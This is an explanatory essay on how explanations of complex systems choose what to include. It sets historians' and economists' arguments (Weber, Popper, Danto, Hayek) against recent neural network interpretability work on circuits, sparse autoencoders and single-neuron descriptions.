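# How much of a system's internals an explanation must include: selection criteria in social science and in neural network interpretability

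## What are the internals of a neural network, and what does it mean to explain them?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Nobody writes down the steps such a program should follow, and its developers usually do not know what steps it follows after training. Interpretability researchers try to find out. They publish interpretability reports, which describe what happens inside a trained network when it produces some behaviour, and every such report leaves out nearly all of what happened. Historians and economists leave out just as much when they explain a war or a recession. Anyone who explains a complex system needs a selection criterion, meaning a rule for choosing which facts about the system to include.

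Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, made by Meta, is a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues. When a user asks it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses about eight billion stored numbers to compute the answer, "Austin". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how the network arrives at this answer and names 23 neurons, which are small computing units. The network has about 459,000 such neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

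To choose the 23 neurons, they first estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output and kept the 257 that supplied at least half a percent of the total. Then they read a language model's short English descriptions of these neurons and picked out by hand the 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and left the other 234 out of the finished diagram.

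The six groups match those that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had found in a different network, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The match is some evidence that the groups are real, but it is weaker than it looks because Arora and colleagues already had the earlier study when they chose their 23 neurons by hand. The match also does not show whether a better report would have named 23 neurons, 5 or all 257.

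### The parts of a network

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. At the end, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

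Weights are numbers set during training that stay the same afterwards, whatever the text. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, so they change with the input. If a unit receives a 3 and multiplies it by 2, the 2 is a weight and the 3 is an activation.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. In the textbook version, the rule turns negative sums into zero. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give −2 and therefore zero. In the Dallas case, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds to various places in Texas, and another is described as "primarily Houston", so the group's label is already a simplification.

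Neurons work on one token at a time, while attention heads move information between tokens. The word "Dallas" is in the middle of the question and the answer comes at the end, so attention heads have to carry some information about Dallas to the end.

A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents internally, for example that the text is about Texas or that the next word should be a capital city. The network may represent it with a single neuron or with a direction in its activations, a fixed pattern across many neurons that can vary in strength. Researchers also use "feature" for the neuron or pattern itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends using philosophers' terms for this distinction, calling the property the content of a representation and the part of the network that represents it the vehicle.

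Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, reviewed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons as long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to separate these features. It approximates the original activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The word "Dallas" might activate a few dozen features out of a million, and a researcher can then look up which other texts activate the same ones. Arora and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders are necessary, because plain neurons gave equally compact explanations on the tasks they tried.

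A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is one example. Another comes from grammar. A language model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of that preference on sentences of this type.

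Researchers ablate a component by switching it off or replacing its value, then observing what changes. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of texts, which keeps it closer to the values that the rest of the network normally receives. Researchers can also steer a neuron, which means multiplying its activation by a chosen factor, possibly a negative one. The formal tests of circuits all build on such interventions.

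### Description and explanation

Unlike a description, which states what is the case, an explanation answers a why-question. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) build their account of the field on that idea. In their example, someone notices that ice cream sells better on days with more shark attacks. The pattern may be reliable enough to predict sales, but it doesn't explain them, because the likely cause of both is hot weather, which brings people to the beach.

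The shark statistics fail as an explanation because they contain no causes, but a description that contains every cause can also be a poor explanation. One example is a network's computational trace, the record of every calculation it performs on one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a trace always exists and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They call it "the straightforward explanation", but usually a bad one, since it is neither concise nor illuminating. For the Dallas question, it would list billions of multiplications without distinguishing those that carried the information about Texas from those that made no difference to the answer.

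Which lines of the trace matter depends on what one wants to explain. Philosophers call this the explanandum, and it must be stated precisely enough to determine which facts are relevant. Suppose a train arrives an hour late because of a signal fault. The fault explains why the train was late rather than on time, but not why it was late rather than cancelled. To explain the latter, one must add that engineers repaired the signal within the hour. Explanations of the form "why this rather than that" are called contrastive explanations, and different contrasts require different facts about the same event.

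The same thing happens inside Llama. Suppose we ask why it output "Austin" and not the capital of some other state. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the network still produced state capitals, but the wrong ones, so those two neurons belong in the answer. If we ask instead why it output "Austin" and not "Texas", the answer involves a neuron in the "say a capital" group. Steering that neuron alone flipped the network's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 questions of the same form. Both answers are correct, and they have no neuron in common. Someone who asks only "why 'Austin'?" seems to need both, together with whatever makes the network produce a place name, or an English word at all, and it is hard to see where that list would stop.

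Sometimes the explanandum depends on the formula used to measure importance. For the grammar sentences, Arora and colleagues measured a neuron's importance by its effect on the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A neuron that adds 3 to both logits leaves this difference unchanged and so counts as unimportant, even though it raises the logit of "are". For the state capitals, they used the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that adds 3 to each of the five raises the sum by 15 and counts as important. Only the difference corresponds to a contrastive question, why the model favors "are" over "is", so a reader who skips the formulas may not notice that the question has changed.

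An explanandum can also vary in range, from one answer to one question to an ability that shows up in thousands of answers. Sharkey and colleagues describe part of the history of interpretability as a shift from asking why a network made a particular decision to asking how it solves a general class of problems. The diagrams of the Dallas case concern a single input. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such diagrams "execution traces" and contrast them with general algorithms. The method can show how a network adds 57 and 39, but not, directly, how it adds any two numbers. To learn that, researchers have to compare many related inputs and work out what they share.

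### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Most research on circuits and features is called mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations.

An explanation is model-level if it concerns the network itself, not the software around it. A language model itself only produces a probability for each possible next token, and a separate program picks one. If a chatbot uses a search engine to find the capital of Texas, an explanation of its answer that mentions the search concerns the larger system, so it falls outside mechanistic interpretability.

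An explanation of a neural network is "ontic" if the things it refers to exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with a pen that falls off a desk. Someone might claim that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation has causes in the right order, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect and leaves no unexplained gap. For example, a metal rod gets longer when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart on average. Saying that the rod expands because all metals expand when heated cites a law but leaves out these steps.

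Falsifiability requires an explanation to make predictions that could turn out wrong, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) explains. For example, in the Dallas case, if Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "Texas" as an intermediate step to reach "Austin", then replacing its "Texas" features with "California" features should change the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement, and the answer changed as predicted.

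Sharkey and colleagues define the field differently, as the study of the mechanisms by which networks generalise, or handle inputs that were not in their training data. Under that definition, an explanation of one answer about Dallas is useful mainly for what it shows about how the network produces other answers.

Of the four conditions, the ban on gaps comes closest to a rule about how much to include, but it is hard to apply strictly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the Haiku study, acknowledges that its diagrams show what information attention heads moved from one token to another but not why they moved it. That looks like a gap, although the definition does not specify how detailed the steps must be. The complete trace has no gaps, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves find it unilluminating.

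They also separate two meanings of faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches the network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's internal steps. For questions like the one about Dallas, a table that lists every American city with its state's capital would give the same outputs as a network that answers them all correctly. But Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to "Austin" in Haiku, one through "Texas" and one directly from "Dallas", and the table has nothing that corresponds to the route through "Texas".

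### Two questions

Ameisen and colleagues give figures for how much an interpretability report leaves out. Their method draws a graph of the active features and their influence on one another, and even for a short text the graph can have millions of connections. They typically discard nine tenths of the features and other nodes, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, still too many to interpret at once. Lindsey and colleagues therefore merge nodes by hand into a few labelled groups, and describe the resulting diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications".

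A full description of a system, meaning a statement of everything true of it in some fixed vocabulary, may be possible in principle, and explanations may be selective only because researchers lack the time or tools to give one. This is more plausible for neural networks than for most things. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Nobody has such a record for a society or a past event. It is less clear whether a complete record of a network's numbers is also a complete description in the vocabulary of features.

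The other question is how to choose what to include when a full description is impossible or useless. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that tried to describe everything to a map as large as the world. People who agree that an explanation must leave things out can still disagree about which things. In the report on Llama, six of the 23 neurons form a group labeled "state". Arora and colleagues steered each of the six groups of neurons in turn, and "state" was the only one that never changed the network's top answer. A rule that includes only what changes the answer would exclude those six neurons, but a rule that includes every step the network takes between the question and the answer may well keep them.

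## Can a society or a past event be described completely?

Nobody has described a society or a past event completely, and the obvious reason is that records are missing. Most of what people said and did in the seventeenth century, for example, left no trace. But in the twentieth century Max Weber, Karl Popper, Arthur Danto and Friedrich Hayek each argued that even perfect records would not be enough. Their reasons differ, and some are much better than others.

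### Weber and Popper on endless detail

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) that an exhaustive causal account of any concrete event is "not only practically impossible--it is simply nonsense". His example was a single act of exchange. Suppose a customer buys a loaf of bread. One could record the price, the baker's tone of voice, the weight of the coins, and the customer's reasons for choosing this shop. Weber held that each observation can be broken into further observations without end. The causes are endless too, since the baker, the coins and the customer's hunger all have causes of their own.

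Weber claimed both that there are too many facts to list and that nothing in the facts marks some of them as important. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other.

A single rule can cover infinitely many facts, as "multiply a whole number by two" covers all the even numbers. Weber argued that laws could not cover social life in this way, because even someone who knew every law of society would still have to describe some particular state of it. He compared the problem to astronomy. To calculate where the planets will be next year, astronomers need to know where the planets are now as well as the laws of mechanics. The present positions follow from earlier ones, which follow from still earlier ones, and the laws alone never supply a starting point.

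The length of a complete description depends on its vocabulary. A baker's accounts might record each sale by date, item, price and method of payment, and in that vocabulary four entries describe a sale completely. The list becomes endless only if the observer may keep adding new kinds of fact, such as the tone of voice or the wear on the coins. Weber allowed this because he thought that the problems people care about keep changing, so no permanent system of concepts could cover everything worth knowing about a culture.

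His claim about importance holds up better, because it applies even to short and complete records. The score sheet of a forty-move chess game lists every move. Someone who wants to know why White lost will pick out different moves from someone who wants to know why the game went on so long, and nothing on the sheet makes either question more important. Weber contrasted lawyers with social scientists. A lawyer is interested in the general features of exchange, which were much the same in antiquity as in 1904. Weber wanted to know how mass exchange had become a basic part of modern life. Neither could choose between these questions just by learning more about sales.

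In Weber's view, researchers' values determine what they study and how far back they trace its causes (his criterion of value relevance), but whether one thing caused another does not depend on those values. He called it "nonsense" to ask for all the causes of an event in its full reality because such a request does not specify what is to be explained, so nothing could count as a complete answer.

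Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, made a related argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The book criticizes, among other views, holism, the view that social scientists should study societies as wholes. Popper distinguished two meanings of "whole". A melody is a whole in the first sense because it has a structure that stays the same when someone plays it in another key. Scientists can study wholes of this kind because they need to attend to only some of a thing's properties. In the second sense, a whole is all the properties of a thing together with all the relations between its parts. Popper argued that nobody can study a whole in this sense, however small the thing is, because every description includes some aspects of a thing and leaves out others.

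Popper borrowed an example from the philosopher Heinrich Gomperz. When a sparrow flutters about, one can truly say that a bird is flying, that an animal is moving, that energy is changing form, or that the poor thing is frightened. Popper thought that such a list could never end. Even if he was right, an endless list of truths can contain little information, because some truths follow from others. Anyone who knows that a bird is flying can work out that an animal is moving. Philosophers still disagree about whether the sparrow's fear follows from a complete physical description of it. If it does, the vocabulary of physics might be enough. Popper therefore needs both the observation that each sentence selects only some aspects of what it describes and the premise that no single vocabulary captures everything the others can express.

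Popper added that a study of the whole of society would have to include the study itself, and so could never be complete. This difficulty affects sociologists who describe their own society, but not a historian of seventeenth-century Bohemia, whose book is not part of what it describes.

### Danto's Ideal Chronicler

In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down immediately. When Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors and their secretary out of a castle window in May 1618, the Chronicler would have recorded the argument, the fall and everyone's thoughts. But he could not have written "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody knew in 1618 that the war would go on until 1648.

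Danto called this a narrative sentence. Such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. Van den Akker's *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025) explains the idea with another of Danto's examples. Someone watching Jones can see whether he is planting a rose, but not that he is planting a prize-winning rose, because the competition has not taken place yet. Historians use such sentences all the time to state what an event led to. Danto inferred that a complete description of an event would have to place it in every story it belongs to, and that people who do not know the future cannot do this.

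It is less clear how much the Chronicler misses. Haddock points out in *Danto's Dialectic* that only the most recent events in the Chronicle lack a recorded future. By the end of 1648 it contains both the scene at the window and the peace treaties, so a reader can connect the two and write the sentence about the Thirty Years War that the Chronicle itself lacks. Danto's argument therefore shows that a description written at the time is never final, but not that the seventeenth century can never be described completely. It is hard to say how long one would have to wait for a complete description, since a historian in 2300 may connect 1618 with something that has not happened yet.

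Danto also counted every sentence about a cause and its effect as a narrative sentence. Haddock concludes that the Chronicler cannot write that striking a match caused it to light, or even that someone rang a bell, if ringing a bell means doing something that causes a sound. The Chronicler can still write that she *is* ringing the bell, or that she is writing a book. But people are often writing books that they never finish, and Haddock suggests, without claiming to have proved it, that such sentences do not refer to any particular event. If that is right, the Chronicle leaves out all human actions as well as causes, so it is hardly a complete record. Some of what it lacks is missing because Danto requires the Chronicler to write each entry at once and never go back to it.

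Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that the thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge* (2026), which defends Virmajoki against a critic, compares the case to fatherhood. A man becomes a father when his child is born, even if the birth changes nothing in him and he doesn't know about it. Likewise, the length of the war related what happened at the window to later events but did not change it. On this view, the Chronicler may well have recorded every property the event had. That seems right, but it does little to show that a complete description is possible, because a full description also has to include an event's relations to other events, just as a man's biography has to mention his children even if fatherhood changed nothing in him.

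The same paper follows the logician Gottlob Frege in holding that truths have no date. If so, it was already true in 1618 that a thirty-year war was beginning, and the Chronicler left out a truth he could not have known. Danto thought instead that statements about an open future are not yet true or false. Both views imply that the Chronicle of 1618 is incomplete now, but on Danto's view it omitted nothing when the Chronicler wrote it.

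*What did Danto show?* accepts that the Chronicle is inadequate as history, but denies that this reveals anything special about history. It gives two reasons why someone with perfect information about the present may still be unable to explain an event. The first is that the outcome is sometimes still open. When a population of animals splits in two, no biologist can know until many generations later whether a new species has begun. The second is that sometimes nobody has the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in Wales, without noticing the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left around them. Darwin later thought these as plain as the remains of a house fire. The glacier had melted thousands of years earlier, so what they missed did not depend on any future event. Old astronomical photographs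 also contain images of black holes that the people who took them could not have recognised.

Such cases also occur in biology, geology and astronomy, so they do not set history apart. The paper also rejects the philosopher Paul Roth's argument that they require a special narrative kind of explanation. On a common view, a cause is something one could change in order to change the effect. This view also fits the scene in Prague, although nobody could have applied it there before the war had happened. The paper sees little practical importance in this. Everyone already knows that an explanation has to wait for the outcome and that new concepts may overturn old explanations, and neither is a reason to stop investigating.

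These objections succeed against Danto's claim about history, but they make his claim about description more general. If a missing concept can leave a record incomplete, then a valley or a star is as hard to describe completely as a war. Waiting until events are over does not solve this, because there is no obvious limit to the concepts people might still invent.

### Hayek on minds that explain themselves

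The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that the limit lies in whoever does the explaining. His book about the brain, *The Sensory Order* (1952), starts from the idea that an explanation always covers only the properties shared by a class of things. Someone who understands clockwork knows how a mechanism can turn two hands at constant speeds, but cannot predict from this exactly how fast a particular clock will run before anyone has built it. Hayek called such an account an explanation of the principle. He thought that, strictly speaking, all explanations are of this kind, but some include far more detail than others.

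One can usually add detail to a model of a clock until it fits, but physicists will probably never predict the shape of one ocean wave at one place and time. They may know exactly how waves form, but too many factors affect each one. Hayek thought economics was in a similar position. He called markets, organisms and minds complex phenomena, and, as Fiori (2009) recounts in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, he measured their complexity by the number of variables a theory of them must contain. He thought statistics does not remove the difficulty, because it treats individuals as if they had no systematic connections with one another. Economists can explain the kind of pattern a market produces, but not every detail of it.

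A full explanation in Hayek's sense needs both an adequate theory and information about all the particular circumstances, as Scheall notes in *A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's "Epistemic Turn"* (2014). In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that investigators of a market will hardly ever know or be able to measure all of these circumstances. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that Hayek's position implies a shortage of theory as well as of data. If the theory is underspecified, even complete data will not yield a full explanation.

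Hayek claimed a stricter limit for the mind, that no brain can ever fully explain itself. To explain something, he thought, a brain has to model it, which means classifying its parts. He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings used to classify it, and a classifying apparatus's complexity by the number of classes to which it can respond differently. If each heading is a yes-or-no property, three properties allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object, so an apparatus that treats every kind differently needs eight responses. For *n* properties it needs 2ⁿ, which is more than a million for 20 properties. On these measures the apparatus is always more complex than the things it classifies, and Hayek concluded that it cannot fully explain anything as complex as itself.

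He gave two examples. A machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond to many lengths, while each object has only one. A calculating machine whose display goes up to 999,999,999 can add 500 million different pairs of numbers to get that total alone, so the number of calculations it can perform is far too large for it to display.

The calculating machine can add about 250 quadrillion different pairs of numbers. That figure is too long for its display when written out in full, but a machine with the same number of digits could show it as 2.5 × 10¹⁷, so the example is weaker than it looks.

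The main argument has a similar weakness, because it compares a count of properties with a count of combinations of properties. Twenty switches, each on or off, have more than a million possible settings. A device with 20 switches can therefore have a different setting for every kind of object with 20 yes-or-no properties, though it is no more complex than the objects if complexity is measured by counting parts. A circuit diagram also covers how a device would behave in countless situations that never arise, without listing them, which answers a reply Hayek could make, that a model of a brain must cover such situations too. A device cannot hold a separate model of every possible device of its own kind, but explaining one brain does not require that. Programmers sometimes write, as an exercise, a program that prints its own complete code, so a system can contain a full description of itself,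 at least in some vocabulary. This does not show that a system can predict its own behaviour before it happens.

Fiori raises a different difficulty, that the number of variables depends on the level of analysis. A theory of single neurons needs billions of variables to cover a brain, whereas a theory of memory or attention might need a dozen. Hayek's measure is therefore undefined until someone chooses the level.

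Even if the argument were sound for a single brain, it would not show that brains can't be explained. Hayek wrote only that we cannot explain the brain in detail "by means of the same brain". A thousand scientists with computers form a much larger classifying apparatus than any one of them. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory in this direction and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of individual contributions. By Hayek's measure, nothing prevents such a group from explaining one brain in detail, although perhaps none of its members could keep the whole explanation in mind. Such an explanation may be good enough for prediction, but anyone who wants to understand the brain would still need a shorter account, and someone would have to choose what to include in it.

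The limit applies again if the group tries to explain its own society, because that society includes the scientists and their computers and so is at least as complex as they are. Popper makes much the same point about a study that has to include itself. Neither argument applies to the past, because today's historians and their computers are not part of, for example, seventeenth-century Bohemia. They lack records of it, but Hayek's argument does not show that their minds and computers are not complex enough to explain it.

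### Limited minds, open vocabularies and the future

These arguments can be sorted by what would make each one fail. Hayek's depends on the limits of minds, since it would not apply to a large enough apparatus outside the system. Weber's claim about the number of facts also depends on those limits, insofar as the list is merely too long for a human to finish, since a faster or longer-lived investigator could get further down it.

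Darwin had plenty of time to examine the rocks in Cwm Idwal, but he did not think of glaciers, so greater speed would not have helped him. The endless aspects of Weber's sale and Popper's sparrow pose the same kind of problem, because anyone may extend the vocabulary used to describe them. Investigators can avoid this problem by agreeing on a fixed vocabulary, as the baker does in the accounts. Their description is then complete only in that vocabulary, and it may leave out what somebody else wants to know.

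Danto's argument depends on what happens after an event, so it matters less for some questions than for others. Anyone could state the length of the Thirty Years War once it ended in 1648, but the war's significance may keep changing for as long as there are historians. The future is therefore no obstacle to describing a process that has ended, unless the question concerns its later effects.

Weber's claim about importance still holds after all of these changes. An investigator with unlimited memory, a fixed vocabulary and no later events to wait for could write down every fact, but the facts alone would not give them a reason to report one rather than another. A neural network's computational trace for a single input records a finished calculation entirely in numbers, and it is about as close as anyone has come to such a complete record.

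## If every number in a neural network is known, is the network fully described?

Anyone can download all of the roughly eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Together with the rules for combining them, these weights determine every logit the network will compute for any text. Historians have no comparably complete description of what they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers start with the formula and have to do experiments to find out how it works, whereas physicists observe things and look for the formulas behind them.

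The weights describe the network completely, but only in numbers. To say that a neuron responds to places in Texas, one must also know which texts mention places in Texas, and that is a fact about English and geography that does not appear among the weights. The weights determine how the network responds to any text, but someone who has them does not automatically know the responses. With an atlas and unlimited time, that person could work out what every neuron responds to by running the network on every possible text. But Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁵¹ different texts of just ten tokens.

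### The straightforward explanation

A computational trace meets all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a valid explanation. It is falsifiable because anyone can rerun the network on the same question and check whether it produces the same numbers. Unlike the 23-neuron diagram of the Dallas answer, the trace contains no approximations.

Validity is only a minimum, however. In their paper on evaluating explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list further virtues that make one valid explanation better than another, and the trace does badly on several of them. It is not simple, since someone reading it at one multiplication per second would need more than two centuries to get through a single token. It also does badly on what they call co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation accounts for several observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each one alone. The question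 about Chicago needs a separate trace from the one about Dallas, and neither trace marks what the two have in common.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A table of a pendulum's positions over an hour can run to thousands of lines, but one equation and a starting position can reproduce it, and the equation gives a better understanding of the pendulum than the table does. They add that shortness is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. For an adding machine, these would be what it computes (sums), the procedure it follows (adding column by column and carrying digits) and the gears that carry out the procedure. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network at the level of the gears, but they don't know the procedure it follows.

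Management researchers ran into a similar problem with computer models in the 1960s. The more completely a model reproduces a complex system, the harder the model is to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system. In 1971, John Dutton and William Starbuck named this Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, who had built a simulation of a business firm. A network's trace is the extreme case, because it is the calculation itself, written out, rather than a model of it.

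The paradox applies to people who try to understand a model by reading it. A perfect copy is still very useful for experiments. Economists cannot rerun a recession with one bank removed, but Arora and colleagues could suppress two neurons in Llama and ask the Dallas question again. Complete access to a network's numbers makes explanations much easier to find and test, even though the numbers themselves are a poor explanation.

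### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

A full description in terms of features would be far more useful than one in terms of numbers. It would need enough features that every activation in the network is a sum of some of them. For several years researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply these features. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was "not a natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The features that sparse autoencoders found looked much easier to interpret.

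In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it could be broken down into simpler ones). They tested this mainly on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using eight sparse autoencoders whose lists ranged from 768 features to 98,304. The longer lists reconstructed the network's activations better, but with diminishing returns. The first doubling, from 768 features to 1,536, cut the average squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, while the last cut it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

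One problem with short lists is that they omit information. Leask and colleagues moved individual features from a longer list into a shorter one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added information that the shorter list lacked. Of the 1,536 features on the second-shortest list, 657 had no close counterpart on the shortest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the shortest list did considerably worse on texts where that feature was active.

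Longer lists have the opposite problem, because some of their features are combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features covers every case with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A list of nine, one for each combination, covers every case with only one active. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once, so a large enough one tends to learn "blue square" as a single feature. Both lists describe the activations correctly, and the activations don't determine which is the real one.

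To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder to break down the 49,152 features of a long list into combinations of 2,304 simpler ones. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. When a language model was given the descriptions of the parts, it picked the right original out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the breakdown captured only 55% of the variance in the features, so the experiment shows that many features on the long list are at least partly composite, not that the shorter list contains their true components. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the length of the list to suit their task.

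If longer lists kept reducing the error, one could still hope for a complete description, even if not a unique one. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error, which researchers call dark matter. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, had already worried that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

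Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error they could predict with a linear formula, which multiplies the numbers in the original activation by fixed weights and adds up the results. A missing feature should leave an error that such a formula can predict. For example, if a list has no feature for chemistry, the error on a chemistry text includes the part of the activation that points in the chemistry direction, which a linear formula can calculate. In tests on three language models, linear formulas predicted about half of the error and often more than 90% of the variation in its size.

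In the middle layers of two of the models, the other half of the error stayed about the same size while the lists of features grew by orders of magnitude, which suggests that no list, however long, would remove it. This half also affects the network's predictions, which improved roughly in proportion to its size when Engels and colleagues added it back to the reconstruction. They argue that it probably does not consist of features that the sparse autoencoder has yet to learn. One piece of evidence is that a new sparse autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linearly predictable part, but the difference is small. Some of this error may also come from the sparse autoencoder rather than the network, because the autoencoder's output partly determines it.

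These results count against sparse autoencoders, which are only one tool. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that every network has a unique idealised explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and this could be true even if sparse autoencoders never find that explanation. It could also be false, in which case there would be several good lists of features and researchers would have to choose among them.

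### The return to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures do not measure the same thing. They also come from different networks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, when Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the network from the 2023 project, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

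In an image model called InceptionV1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, took this now-standard example as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron to save space. He now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. He gives a similar account of a language model neuron that first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He thinks neurons develop new responses from earlier ones and rarely mix things arbitrarily.

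It is debatable whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Cammarata himself says that the percentage depends on what one counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one considers. The neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The count of jobs per neuron, like the length of a feature list, therefore depends partly on the investigator's choices. The evidence that the jobs are usually *related* does not depend on the exact count, and it is the more important finding, because a neuron has a short description only if its jobs are related.

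In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap avoid some of the difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. Facts are a harder case, because researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. Even so, the fact was still readable, because the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related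 to it.

A stricter test of a description is to use it in place of the neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Another model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description alone. Switching a neuron off damages the network's predictions, and substituting the predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The descriptions are therefore good but incomplete, and the result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have unrelated functions.

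They also found that weak activations matter surprisingly little. When, for each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. But the weakest neurons differ from token to token, so nobody could permanently delete them from the model.

The remaining few percent can also be a very large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, the account of a single token would take more than 7,000 pages at 40 lines a page. This is much better than two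 centuries of multiplications, and a researcher could search it for particular words. But nobody could read it through, and it would not show how the neurons work together.

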